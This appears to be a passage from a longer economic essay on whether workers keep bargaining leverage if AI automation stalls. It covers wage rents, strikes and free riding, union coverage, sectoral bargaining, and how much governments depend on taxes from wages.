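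Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a robot can do the work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by buying the robot, while the welder loses $7. If the job had paid $20, the firm would have kept the welder. Firms therefore tend to automate jobs that pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, even if machines are equally good at every job.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this in two ways with American data from 1980 to 2016. First, they divided workers into detailed demographic groups and compared automation's effect on wages at different levels within each group. If machines took the jobs that paid rents, the better-paid members of a group should have lost more than the worst-paid. They did, and the losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

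They then estimated the rents from pay differences between industries and occupations, the pay cuts people took after losing a job, and how often people quit, since people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. American workers had moved out of high-rent jobs over the period, and the shift was largest among the groups most exposed to automation.

Workers in the exposed groups lost jobs to automation that had paid, on average, about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. The loss of this extra pay, or rent, explains about a fifth of the fall in these groups' relative wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation caused 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, including 10 percentage points from lost rents.

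Firms adopted this automation partly to avoid paying rents, meaning wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. The cost savings would have raised productivity by 3 percent, but automation also pushed people into jobs where they produced less, which offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

These findings suggest that workers who turn leverage into high pay are more likely to lose their jobs to machines, but do not quite show that employers automate the workers they depend on most. Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of rents leaves out high pay for specialized skills, and people who do bottleneck work after a plateau would probably owe much of their pay to scarce skills. Employers have the same incentive to automate a highly paid job whatever the reason for the high wage, but whether they can depends on whether a machine can do the work.

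The best-paid members of each group had smaller losses, perhaps because machines cannot do some of the jobs with the highest rents. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, that limit lets them escape the extra losses. A plateau in automation could protect people in bottleneck jobs for the same reason.

Their model also assumes that workers cannot save their jobs by accepting less pay. In practice some do, and the threat of automation then lowers their wages instead of eliminating their jobs. Dockworkers and car workers have sometimes won money in exchange for accepting machines, but only when they had the power to block the machines.

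### The incentive that a bottleneck creates

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham was at first hopeful about Korinek and Suh's scenario in which some work is always too complex for machines. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out that if this work keeps paying well, people have an incentive to automate it, and Nottingham found this convincing. The argument is known as endogenous automation because the pace of automation depends on wages and is not fixed in advance.

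Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel offer some support for the idea that employers automate the workers they depend on most in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They point out that most innovation aims to save labor. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. Their focus on saving labor instead suggests that labor holds production back. Inventors are therefore trying to remove the same bottleneck that makes workers valuable.

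An employer can have reason to automate the work of even a small group if a strike by that group would be expensive. Jones and Tonetti, who study how automation contributed to past growth, assume that firms are more likely to automate expensive tasks that make up a large share of costs. On that assumption, a port would be less likely to automate the work of mechanics whose pay is a tiny part of its budget. But replacing them would also save the port what it expects to lose in strikes. If 50 mechanics earn $200,000 each, the port pays them $10 million a year. If a strike would cost $200 million and the port thinks there is a 10 percent chance of one each year, it also expects to lose $20 million a year to strikes. A machine that costs $25 million a year to run would be too expensive if it saved only wages, but it would save the port $5 million a year if it also prevented strikes.

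Some evidence suggests that employers think this way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research showing that firms under scrutiny over labor issues invest in AI automation rather than in other information technology. Firms might do this to save money as well as to avoid disputes, so the finding is only suggestive.

The port also has cheaper options than a machine. It could pay 25 managers $200,000 a year each to learn crane repair and keep in practice. That would cost $5 million a year, and if the training halved expected strike losses, it would save $10 million. The port could do this even if AI stopped improving. It would need human mechanics as much as before but would depend less on the ones it has now.

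Bottleneck workers may help train the machines that replace them. Farboodi and colleagues model an economy in which doing a task produces data that later makes AI better at it. When tasks depend heavily on one another, more effort goes into the tasks for which AI has little data, including those that people do. This may raise wages for a while, but the new data eventually improves AI at the same tasks, and in the long run wages stagnate. If tasks can replace one another more easily, wages can keep growing. This reverses the usual result, in which people gain most when machines can't complete the work without them.

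If employers automate in response to high wages, people should be pushed out of bottleneck work faster than out of jobs where customers want a human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls the products of such jobs "human-intrinsic". High wages for repairing power lines give utilities a strong reason to look for a robot, but a concert promoter who pays a violinist a high fee has no reason to build a robot violinist if nobody will buy a ticket. Over time, people could be left with well-paid work that nobody needs in an emergency.

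But employers can have an incentive to automate a job without having the technology to do so. Airlines and governments have had good reasons to automate air traffic control since at least 1981, yet people still do the work. The endogenous automation argument is most convincing if AI keeps improving, because employers could then buy systems that do the work.

### What can still happen after AI stalls

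After a plateau, high wages could not make AI capable of tasks it cannot do. They could still speed up the adoption of systems that already exist. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. It saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI on each task, but each further task is harder to fit into its operations. With many competing firms, the share it chooses is

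α = (w − c)/k

Here α is the share of tasks, w is the wage per task, c is what AI costs per task, and k measures how quickly the difficulty of fitting AI into the firm rises. The table shows how α changes with each of these, with every amount in dollars:

| Situation | Wage (w) | AI cost (c) | Difficulty (k) | Tasks given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 140 | 50% |
| AI becomes cheaper to run | 100 | 10 | 140 | 64% |
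| Firm redesigns its workflow | 100 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Workers win a raise | 120 | 30 | 140 | 64% |
| Workers accept a pay cut | 80 | 30 | 140 | 36% |

None of these changes requires AI to learn anything new. A 20 percent raise leads to as much automation as a two-thirds drop in the cost of AI.

The formula assumes that AI can do every task if the firm is willing to pay for it, but under a plateau there is an upper limit. If existing AI can do only 60 percent of the tasks, the firm stops at 60 percent whether the wage is $120 or $200. Workers who win a raise before the firm reaches that limit, perhaps in the first few years after the plateau, speed up the loss of their jobs. Once the firm has reached it, perhaps ten years after the plateau, those still employed can win raises without causing any more automation by AI.

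Firms are unlikely to limit automation on their own, even when doing so would leave the industry as a whole better off. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales across the industry, but each firm bears only a small part of that loss. Suppose each replaced worker spends $35 less on the industry's products. Together, the firms would make the most profit by automating 25 percent of tasks, but each does better by automating 50 percent, whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and profit sharing reduce this excess automation, but only a tax on automation eliminates it.

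A firm may be able to get rid of the work that AI cannot do. If AI cannot handle customers' complicated questions about their bills, a phone company can make its bills simpler. If robots cannot repair a machine in place, the manufacturer can build it from modules that a beginner can swap. Neither change needs better AI, and both reduce the number of skilled people the firm depends on. This is harder in some trades than in others. A utility can replace its billing system in a year or two, but replacing a power grid with one that robots could repair would take decades.

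Even if researchers stop finding better methods, firms could use existing ones to train AI on data from their own workers. Some tasks might then become automatable years after the last breakthrough.

Automating other people's jobs may also lower the wages of workers whose own work AI cannot do. In the bargaining formula, the wage depends on u, what the worker would have without the job. If laid-off office workers crowd into the other jobs a technician could take, those jobs may pay less. For the worker who produces $400 a day, a fall in u from $200 to $150 lowers the wage from $300 to $275, even if no machine can do the job and v is zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo include such "ripple effects" in their estimates. People displaced from one kind of work compete for other kinds, which shifts some of the harm onto other workers. Trades that take years to learn are better protected, because a laid-off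 accountant cannot quickly move into high-voltage repair work.

How fast firms adopt AI also matters, even if the final level of automation is the same. In the model in Levy Yeyati (2026), *Too Fast to Adjust*, displaced workers need retraining, but only a limited number can retrain at once. Most get a place if firms adopt AI slowly, but if adoption is fast, some give up waiting and leave the labor force for good, so they have no labor to withhold when the transition ends. A plateau in AI capabilities fixes how much work AI can take over, but not how quickly firms hand it over. Cheap, mature software might spread faster once companies no longer expect a better version next year.

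### Skills that people stop learning

Anticipatory disinvestment happens when people stop learning or teaching skills because they expect machines to take over the work. It can reduce the number of skilled workers before machines replace anyone. A student who thinks AI will soon write legal contracts may decide not to become a lawyer, and a firm that thinks so may stop training junior ones. Arnoud finds that experience raises pay less in threatened occupations, which gives people a sensible reason not to spend years building skills in them.

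If AI then stalls, some of these decisions will turn out to be mistakes. For example, a trade of 10,000 people might lose 400 to retirement each year and normally replace them with 400 apprentices. If only 100 people a year start training because the rest expect robots to take over, the trade will have 7,000 members after ten years. If the robots never arrive, the country will be short of 3,000 skilled workers.

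The remaining 7,000 might have more leverage than the 10,000 did. An employer facing a strike would find fewer trained people to hire, and each striker would be more valuable. But the leverage would belong to a smaller and older group. The shortage would also raise pay, which should attract new apprentices once people realize that robots will not take the jobs. If training takes five years, the shortage would last at least that long, giving employers time to redesign the work.

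Disinvestment does more lasting harm when the people who could teach a skill retire before anyone notices the mistake. Employers then have to manage without the skill, perhaps by buying from abroad or simplifying their products. A group of workers that had a strong bargaining position may never regain it, even though its work was never automated.

Employers have less reason than apprentices to worry about the loss of training places. A firm that trains a beginner pays for the training, but a competitor can then hire the trained worker away. If AI can do most of what beginners do, their work also no longer helps cover the cost of training them. Each firm may therefore stop taking beginners and hope that other firms will keep training them.

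### Who was losing ground in 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed American evidence about young workers. They used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent across their sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

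Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work, although this was less clear in more recent data on AI use. Employment also fell among young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced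 workers whose jobs rely on practice.

AI may not have caused all of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Adjusting for college might remove part of AI's effect, since AI could be affecting graduates precisely because it is good at what colleges teach. But some of the differences began before ChatGPT appeared, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

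Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians also had more trouble getting jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that a weak job market is at least part of the explanation.

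If AI is responsible for the American pattern, employers have so far used it to avoid hiring the people they depend on least. A strike by 23-year-old customer service agents would put little pressure on most governments. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that earlier automation, by contrast, took many of the better-paid jobs in the groups it affected. One likely reason for the difference is that AI in 2026 was better at textbook knowledge than at the judgment that comes with practice. Employers may want to replace their most expensive experts just as much but not yet be able to. If AI stopped improving at this point, experienced workers would keep their position for the time being, but fewer young people would be gaining the experience to succeed them.

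These studies of employment provide little evidence about bargaining. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers adjusted mainly by changing the number of jobs rather than base pay. In Leduc and Liu's model, by contrast, the threat of automation holds wages down while employment rises. The American figures therefore do not support the idea that AI had greatly weakened young workers' bargaining power by mid-2026, but they cannot rule it out. The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* notes that base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which employers can cut more quietly than salaries.

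Arnoud and Byambasuren measured how the threat of automation affects bargaining, but they studied robots and automation in general, not the AI systems that spread after 2022. To test the European Central Bank economist's claim that AI is already weakening wage bargaining, researchers could study workers whose jobs AI has recently become able to do but whose employers have not adopted it, and check whether they settle for smaller raises than similar workers whose jobs AI cannot do. Counting jobs would not be enough, because an experienced worker who stays employed by no longer asking for a raise would be counted the same way as one who has lost no leverage.

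## Whether workers who keep leverage can use it for everyone

Electricians, nurses and grid engineers might keep their jobs after a plateau and still be unable to stop a government from taking away people's influence. To stop it, they would have to strike together for a demand that also helps other people. In the inequality p × D > C, p is the chance that enough people join and hold out. Partial automation may raise p where it leaves essential work to a few people, because a few dozen workers can organize much more easily than a few million. But a small group is more likely to strike for its own pay than for everybody's rights.

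### The free-rider problem

A free rider enjoys a benefit without helping to provide it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding makes large groups hard to organize even when all their members want the same thing.

The 5,000 railway signallers in the earlier example wanted a settlement worth $150 million, or $30,000 each. A month on strike would cost each of them $5,000. If they all strike and win, each comes out $25,000 ahead. But if each additional striker raises the chance of winning by one five-thousandth, joining adds only $6 to a signaller's expected gain (30,000/5,000) and still costs $5,000. Signallers who cared only about money would go to work and hope the others went on strike.

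On these assumptions, joining pays only if

b/n > c

where b is what each person gains from a win, c is what each loses by striking, and n is the number of people in the group. With the signallers' figures, n has to be less than six. Much larger groups do strike, because unions provide strike pay and because people care what their colleagues think of them. These motives are probably weaker among millions of strangers.

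Even established unions have free riders. In the United States, 1.8 million people had jobs covered by a union contract in 2025 but did not report belonging to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That is about one in nine of the workers unions represented.

A near-total stoppage also requires many separate groups to act at once. If 20 unions each had a 90 percent chance of joining, whatever the others did, the chance of all 20 joining would be only about 12 percent. In reality their decisions affect one another, so a strike may spread quickly or collapse depending on how it starts. But a general strike can fail in many more ways than a strike at one chokepoint, and automation makes incomplete general strikes less damaging.

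### What a small group would strike for

A government can buy off a small group cheaply. Suppose it values a plan to postpone elections at $2 billion, and 50 grid controllers could do $3 billion of damage by striking. If it is sure they will strike, it should drop the plan. But it could offer each of them $1 million to keep working, which would cost only $50 million. Offering five million strikers even $1,000 each would cost $5 billion, which is more than the plan is worth to the government.

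The controllers might refuse the money. They are citizens too, and their families and neighbors would lose the vote along with everyone else. But bottleneck workers can have interests that conflict with other people's. Electricians who build data centers earn more because AI companies are expanding, so a strike to slow AI down would threaten that extra pay.

Most strikes are sectional, meaning that workers strike for their own pay, jobs or conditions. In *WSI Industrial Action Report 2025*, Janssen and Dribbusch (2026) describe how support staff at Berlin's Charité hospital struck for 48 days in 2025 to rejoin the public sector's regional wage agreement, and won a gradual return to it. Janssen and Dribbusch counted 261 disputes in Germany that year. Of the 255 whose aims they could classify, 49 percent were purely about pay, and 27 percent were about getting a collective agreement where none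 applied.

In a solidarity strike, people stop work in support of other workers. In August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, struck over pay and the dismissal of a crane operator. Management soon offered a raise and her job back, and the strike's leader, Lech Wałęsa, declared it over. Strikers from smaller workplaces expected to lose without the shipyard workers and pleaded with them to keep striking. Enough people stayed for the strike to continue on everyone's behalf, and on August 31 the government agreed to allow independent trade unions. The government imposed martial law 16 months later and then banned the new union, Solidarity. It became legal again only in 1989.

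General strikes can have openly political aims. On March 27, 2023, Israel's main union federation, the Histadrut, called one against a government plan to weaken the courts. Flights from the country's main airport stopped, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu postponed the plan that evening. He was also under pressure from months of street protests, many military reservists who were threatening not to serve, and some large employers who supported the stoppage. In July parliament passed one part of the plan anyway, and the Histadrut did not call another general strike. The Supreme Court later struck that law down.

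The Polish and Israeli strikes show that workers can use their leverage for other people, but both had advantages that strikers after a plateau in automation might lack. The Polish state employed most of the country's industrial workers, so a strike at almost any factory was a strike against the government. In Israel, the Histadrut already united workers in many trades. If grid controllers work for one private company and truck mechanics for another, someone has to organize them before they can act together.

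### Legal limits on solidarity and political strikes

Many democracies forbid the kinds of strike that would extend leverage to the most people. Since 1947, American law has banned most strikes meant to pressure a company other than the strikers' own employer. The International Longshoremen's Association can legally close dozens of ports over its own pay. But in 1980 it refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled this illegal, even though the union's aim was political.

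British law has denied protection to almost all sympathy strikes since 1990. German courts generally treat political strikes as unlawful, so German workers may have political aims even though none appear in the German figures. In September 2024, the Histadrut in Israel struck to demand a deal to free hostages in Gaza, but a labor court ruled that the strike was political and ordered it to end that day.

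Sweden is much more permissive, but solidarity strikes can fail even when they are legal. When Tesla's Swedish mechanics struck for a collective agreement in October 2023, dockworkers refused to unload its cars, electricians stopped servicing its chargers and postal workers held back license plates. Two years later Tesla had still not signed. It had found people to do the mechanics' work and other ways to import its cars.

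American unions may have found a partial way around US labor law. The United Auto Workers has asked other unions to let their contracts expire at the end of April 2028, so that they can all strike legally on May 1, each against its own employer. This would solve the timing problem, but it would not make it legal to strike over a political demand. Unions whose employers made good offers would also have a reason to drop out.

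These laws make striking riskier, but workers sometimes break them when enough of them act together. A government trying to remove citizens' influence would have a strong reason to tighten them.

### Where the unions are

Unions are a rough guide to where workers could act together quickly, since they already have members, leaders and money. American union membership in 2025 was highest in public services. Bottleneck work mostly had fewer members:

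| American workers | Union members, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% |
| Police, firefighters and other protective services | 31.3% |
| Utilities | 17.8% |
| Construction and extraction occupations | 16.4% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 13.6% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair occupations | 12.5% |
| Manufacturing | 7.7% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% |
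| Restaurants and bars | 1.8% |
| All employees | 10.0% |

In the public sector, 32.9 percent of employees belonged to unions, compared with 5.9 percent in the private sector. Membership rates in utilities, construction, transportation and repair are all above the private average, so the workers who would probably matter most after a plateau are better organized than most, although more than four in five of them don't belong to a union.

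British workers are in a stronger position. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) puts membership at 22.4 percent of all employees, with 12.1 percent in the private sector and 48.5 percent in the public sector. In transport and storage it is 33.2 percent. But membership has also fallen, from 32.4 percent of employees in 1995.

The AI boom may be helping some of the unions whose members keep their leverage. American construction unions gained about 79,000 members in 2025, and Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* attributes 70 percent of that year's construction growth to data centers. It also warns that the new members might leave if the work runs out. Unions in transportation and warehousing lost about 100,000 covered workers.

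Strikes are concentrated even more heavily in public services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) lists 30 American stoppages of at least 1,000 workers, involving 306,800 in all. Education and health accounted for 196,500 of those workers and manufacturing for only 6,200. Smaller strikes are much more common, and a tracker run by Cornell University and the University of Illinois recorded 303 stoppages of any size.

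Most strikers do not stay out for long. In the major American strikes, public-sector strikers lost an average of about three days each and private-sector strikers about eleven. In Germany, Janssen and Dribbusch estimate that 552,000 strikers lost 645,000 days, little more than a day each, because unions there rely on short warning strikes. If every American employee struck for one day, they would lose nearly 100 times as many working days as strikers lost in all the major strikes of 2025.

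Between 2014 and 2023, Canada lost an average of 108 days a year to strikes per 1,000 employees, compared with 31 in the UK, 21 in Germany, 20 in the United States and only 1 in Sweden, according to Böckler Impuls (2025). At the American rate, an average employee would strike for one day in fifty years. Strike days are a poor measure of leverage, though. In Sweden, about two-thirds of employees belong to unions, and employers usually settle with them before anybody walks out.

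Past strike figures are also a poor guide to what workers could do in a crisis. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* shows that the number of Americans in major strikes rose from 25,300 in 2017 to 485,200 in 2018. A wave of strikes by schoolteachers caused most of the increase.

### Monitoring and cheap communication

Many more Americans say they want a union than have one. The Economic Policy Institute cites survey data in which 43 percent of non-union workers, equivalent to about 56 million people, said they would vote to unionize. Supporting a union at work can be risky in a way that answering a survey is not, and employers' ability to monitor their staff increases that risk.

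A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps explain how watching a few people can stop a large group. Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers. The first will sign up for a union whatever anyone else does, the second will sign once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have signed. If the employer identifies the second worker early and moves that person to another site, the third worker sees only one signature and waits, and so do the 97 after that. The union fails even though all 98 of them would have joined if enough others had.

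Union organizers reported that employers used automated management or surveillance to discourage organizing in 14 percent of U.S. private-sector union elections in 1999–2003 and 32 percent in 2016–2021, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). *Who's Got the Power* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that American labor law was written for a time when bosses had to spy on workers in person, and that AI will probably make these tactics cheaper and more effective. This seems likely, because an employer no longer needs a manager to read thousands of messages. It would remain true even if AI stopped improving, since existing systems already sort messages well.

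European law protects workers somewhat better but has gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) note in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with EU privacy rules and still put excessive pressure on staff. They want the EU to ban employers from monitoring union activity altogether.

Easy communication has the opposite effect, because it lets cautious people see how many others are ready to act. In early 2018, teachers in West Virginia used a private Facebook group to plan a strike in all 55 counties, although they had no legal right to strike. They rejected a first deal that their union leaders had accepted, stayed out for nine school days and won a 5 percent raise for every state employee, including those who had not gone on strike.

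The teachers had some advantages, however. School superintendents closed the schools, which greatly reduced the teachers' risk of losing pay or their jobs. A Facebook group also cannot provide strike pay, which millions of people would need in a long stoppage, and an employer or government that gets into the group can identify the first few volunteers.

### The staff of AI companies and their suppliers

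AI companies depend on a fairly small number of specialists, who might be able to influence how AI is used even if most workers can't. The clearest example of their leverage came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left.

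This was close to a total stoppage, the threat was credible, and the strikers had somewhere to go. But the staff used their leverage to restore an executive, when a planned share sale would have made many of them rich. The episode shows that they could act together, but not that they would do so to protect the public.

Google's employees have tried to influence what their company does with AI. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the US military analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The contract was small by Google's standards, so C was low. In 2024, after sit-ins against a much larger cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 employees and kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons.

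A plateau in AI capabilities would probably reduce AI researchers' leverage more than that of most other workers. A company that loses its best researchers today may fall behind its rivals. If nobody could build a better model, that risk would largely disappear, and the company could keep selling its existing systems. Its staff would still have to maintain them, but a strike by researchers would do little immediate damage.

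Suppliers' workers vary widely in how much leverage they have. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes problems facing American data workers who train AI systems, including low pay, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work. Employers can replace such workers easily. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, the Google contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who checked AI answers. Memory-chip workers have far more leverage, and would keep it after a plateau for as long as AI companies needed new chips. But those at Samsung used theirs to get bonuses for themselves.

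### What unions have won over AI at work

Unions have bargained over AI more often for workers at companies that use it than for workers who make it. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. At Politico, reporters forced management into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools, and management dismantled the tools. ZeniMax, a game company owned by Microsoft, agreed that AI should support workers and not replace them, and that the company would notify the union and negotiate before introducing new tools.

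Equitable Growth's study, by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, is the best evidence of how common such protections are, although it covered automated management and surveillance tools, not AI replacing jobs. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,634 American union members for the study in January and February 2025. Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one provision on these tools, and 42 percent did not know. The most common provision, reported by 23 percent, requires employers to notify workers before introducing a tool. Eighteen percent reported a right to an explanation of how the employer uses the data, and 12 percent reported a right to correct it.

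Members whose unions had prepared to strike during the last negotiations were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision. Members with such provisions were also more likely to feel they had a say over technology at work. As Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges, neither result proves cause and effect, since stronger unions may do better at everything. Overall, 38 percent of members agreed that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology, and 34 percent disagreed.

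A right to be notified can give a union time to strike before the employer's substitutes are ready, even though it does not let workers refuse a machine. It is therefore much more useful to workers who could do real damage by striking.

These gains also reach few people, since union contracts cover 11.2 percent of American employees. Hertel-Fernandez found that the industries where workers report the most monitoring are generally not the ones where unions have won the most protection from it.

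### Bargaining for a whole industry

One way for workers with leverage to share it is sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate minimum terms for everybody in an industry, including people at companies with no union. A union that wins costly limits on AI at one company may only help that company's competitors, whereas an industry-wide rule applies to them too. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* cites research suggesting that sectoral bargaining, combined with other reforms, could more than double the number of Americans covered by a union contract. In European countries that use it, coverage ranges from a little under half of workers in Germany to nearly all in Belgium and Italy.

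Several American groups put forward versions of this in 2026. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November, recommends that Congress remove the federal barrier to state action on multi-employer bargaining over AI. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* proposes public boards that would set pay floors and oversee the use of technology across an industry. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* focuses more on making it easier to form ordinary unions, through the proposed PRO Act.

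The most immediate objection is that federal law prevents states from setting up sectoral bargaining for most private workers, so either Congress would have to act or states would be limited to the workers federal law leaves out. Employers also object that a single standard ignores differences between firms and regions, and can cost jobs where productivity is low. This worry is reasonable for wages but applies less to rules about notice or surveillance.

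Sectoral bargaining could also make free riding worse, because everyone in an industry would get the negotiated terms without having to join a union. Equitable Growth concedes that coverage might grow without membership. A country could then have excellent contracts but very few people prepared to strike for them. France comes close to this. Collective agreements cover nearly all employees there, but only about a tenth belong to a union, although French unions can still get many non-members to join strikes.

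A sectoral system can weaken when employers leave it, as in Germany, where collective bargaining coverage is at a record low. Janssen and Dribbusch found that about 70 percent of the disputes they counted in 2025 were with single companies, including one at Amazon that had lasted 13 years. They cite research concluding that German unions cannot stabilize the system by fighting company by company and need support from the state. Workers who wanted to use sectoral bargaining against their own government could not count on the state's support.

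## Whether governments still depend on taxes from work

Taxes could give working people some influence even if they never organize or strike. A government takes part of almost every wage, so it has a reason to want people to work and earn. If more income comes from machines and the government taxes profits instead of wages, that reason may weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil-rich rentier state, which can be less responsive to its people. But partial automation would shift only part of the tax base from wages to profits, and researchers still disagree about how much oil has harmed democracy.

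### How taxes can buy a say in government

A ruler cannot easily tax people who refuse to cooperate, because they can hide their income, move away or revolt. People can therefore ask for a say in government in return for cooperating. But a ruler with another source of money can leave them untaxed and offer them nothing.

Many historians trace the rise of European parliaments to conflicts over taxation. As Weigel (2020) summarizes the argument in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, wars became too expensive for rulers to fund with land rents and the sale of offices, so they taxed more of their subjects, who resisted until they got concessions. Not everyone accepts this account. Deborah Boucoyannis, whom Weigel cites, stresses how much taxation relied on force. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes John Waterbury's view that heavy taxes in the Middle East led to revolts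 but not to pressure for democracy.

Refusing to pay taxes is also harder than it used to be, because in most rich countries employers deduct them before paying wages. An employee who wants to stop paying has to stop working, work off the books or emigrate. For most employees, the power to withhold taxes is therefore part of their labor leverage, and a strike does some of its damage by reducing tax revenue.

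Lost tax on wages is usually a small part of what a strike costs the government. If the 5,000 railway signallers in the earlier example struck for a month, they would lose $25 million in pay. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government would lose $7.5 million in revenue, compared with the $600 million it expects the whole strike to cost it. It can also borrow to cover a temporary shortfall. Taxes from work probably matter less as leverage in a dispute than as a long-term reason for governments to keep people productive.

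### How much revenue comes from wages

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the best comparable figures. The table gives the main sources of tax revenue in 2023 as percentages of the total, from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax | Taxes on goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 |
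| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| Norway | 23.0 | 22.2 | 28.8 | 23.0 |
| Ireland | 31.1 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 26.2 |

Some personal income tax falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) separates this from the tax on employees' earnings for 29 member countries. On average, income tax on employees' earnings was worth 6.0 percent of GDP, out of 8.6 percent for all personal income tax. If that ratio holds across the OECD, social security contributions and income tax on wages together provide about 42 percent of tax revenue. This slightly overstates the share from employees, because self-employed people also pay contributions. However, it leaves out taxes on goods and services, much of which workers pay out of their wages.

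Governments were not moving away from taxing work. A single worker on the average wage faced taxes equal to 35.1 percent of employment costs in 2025, the highest level since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). The tax mix was changing slowly, though. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax that came from wages fell in 19 of 29 countries, even though the tax on wages grew as a share of GDP in 18 of them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax rose from 12.3 percent of revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023 across 135 countries and territories, many of them outside the OECD.

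The Intelligence Curse says its predictions are coming true when the revenue of rich countries looks like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By that test, the curse had not begun as of 2023.

### When the incentive changes

Suppose a government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. The table shows how much the government collects from each $100 of national income as the labor share falls.

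| Labor share | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Total | Labor's part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18 | $6 | $24 | 75% |
| 40% | $12 | $9 | $21 | 57% |
| 20% | $6 | $12 | $18 | 33% |

Capital provides more revenue than labor when the labor share drops below a third. Total revenue falls by a quarter from the first row to the last. To get back to $24 at a labor share of 20 percent, the government could raise the tax on capital to 22.5 percent, which would cut labor's part of revenue to 25 percent. Or it could tax wages at 60 percent.

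There is a limit to how much it can raise from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that labor taxes can bring in:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here 1 − α is the labor share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum revenue from taxing work is 37.5 percent of GDP at a labor share of 60 percent but only 16.7 percent at a labor share of 20 percent. The average OECD government collects about 34 percent of GDP in taxes, so at the lower labor share it would have to get at least half its revenue elsewhere.

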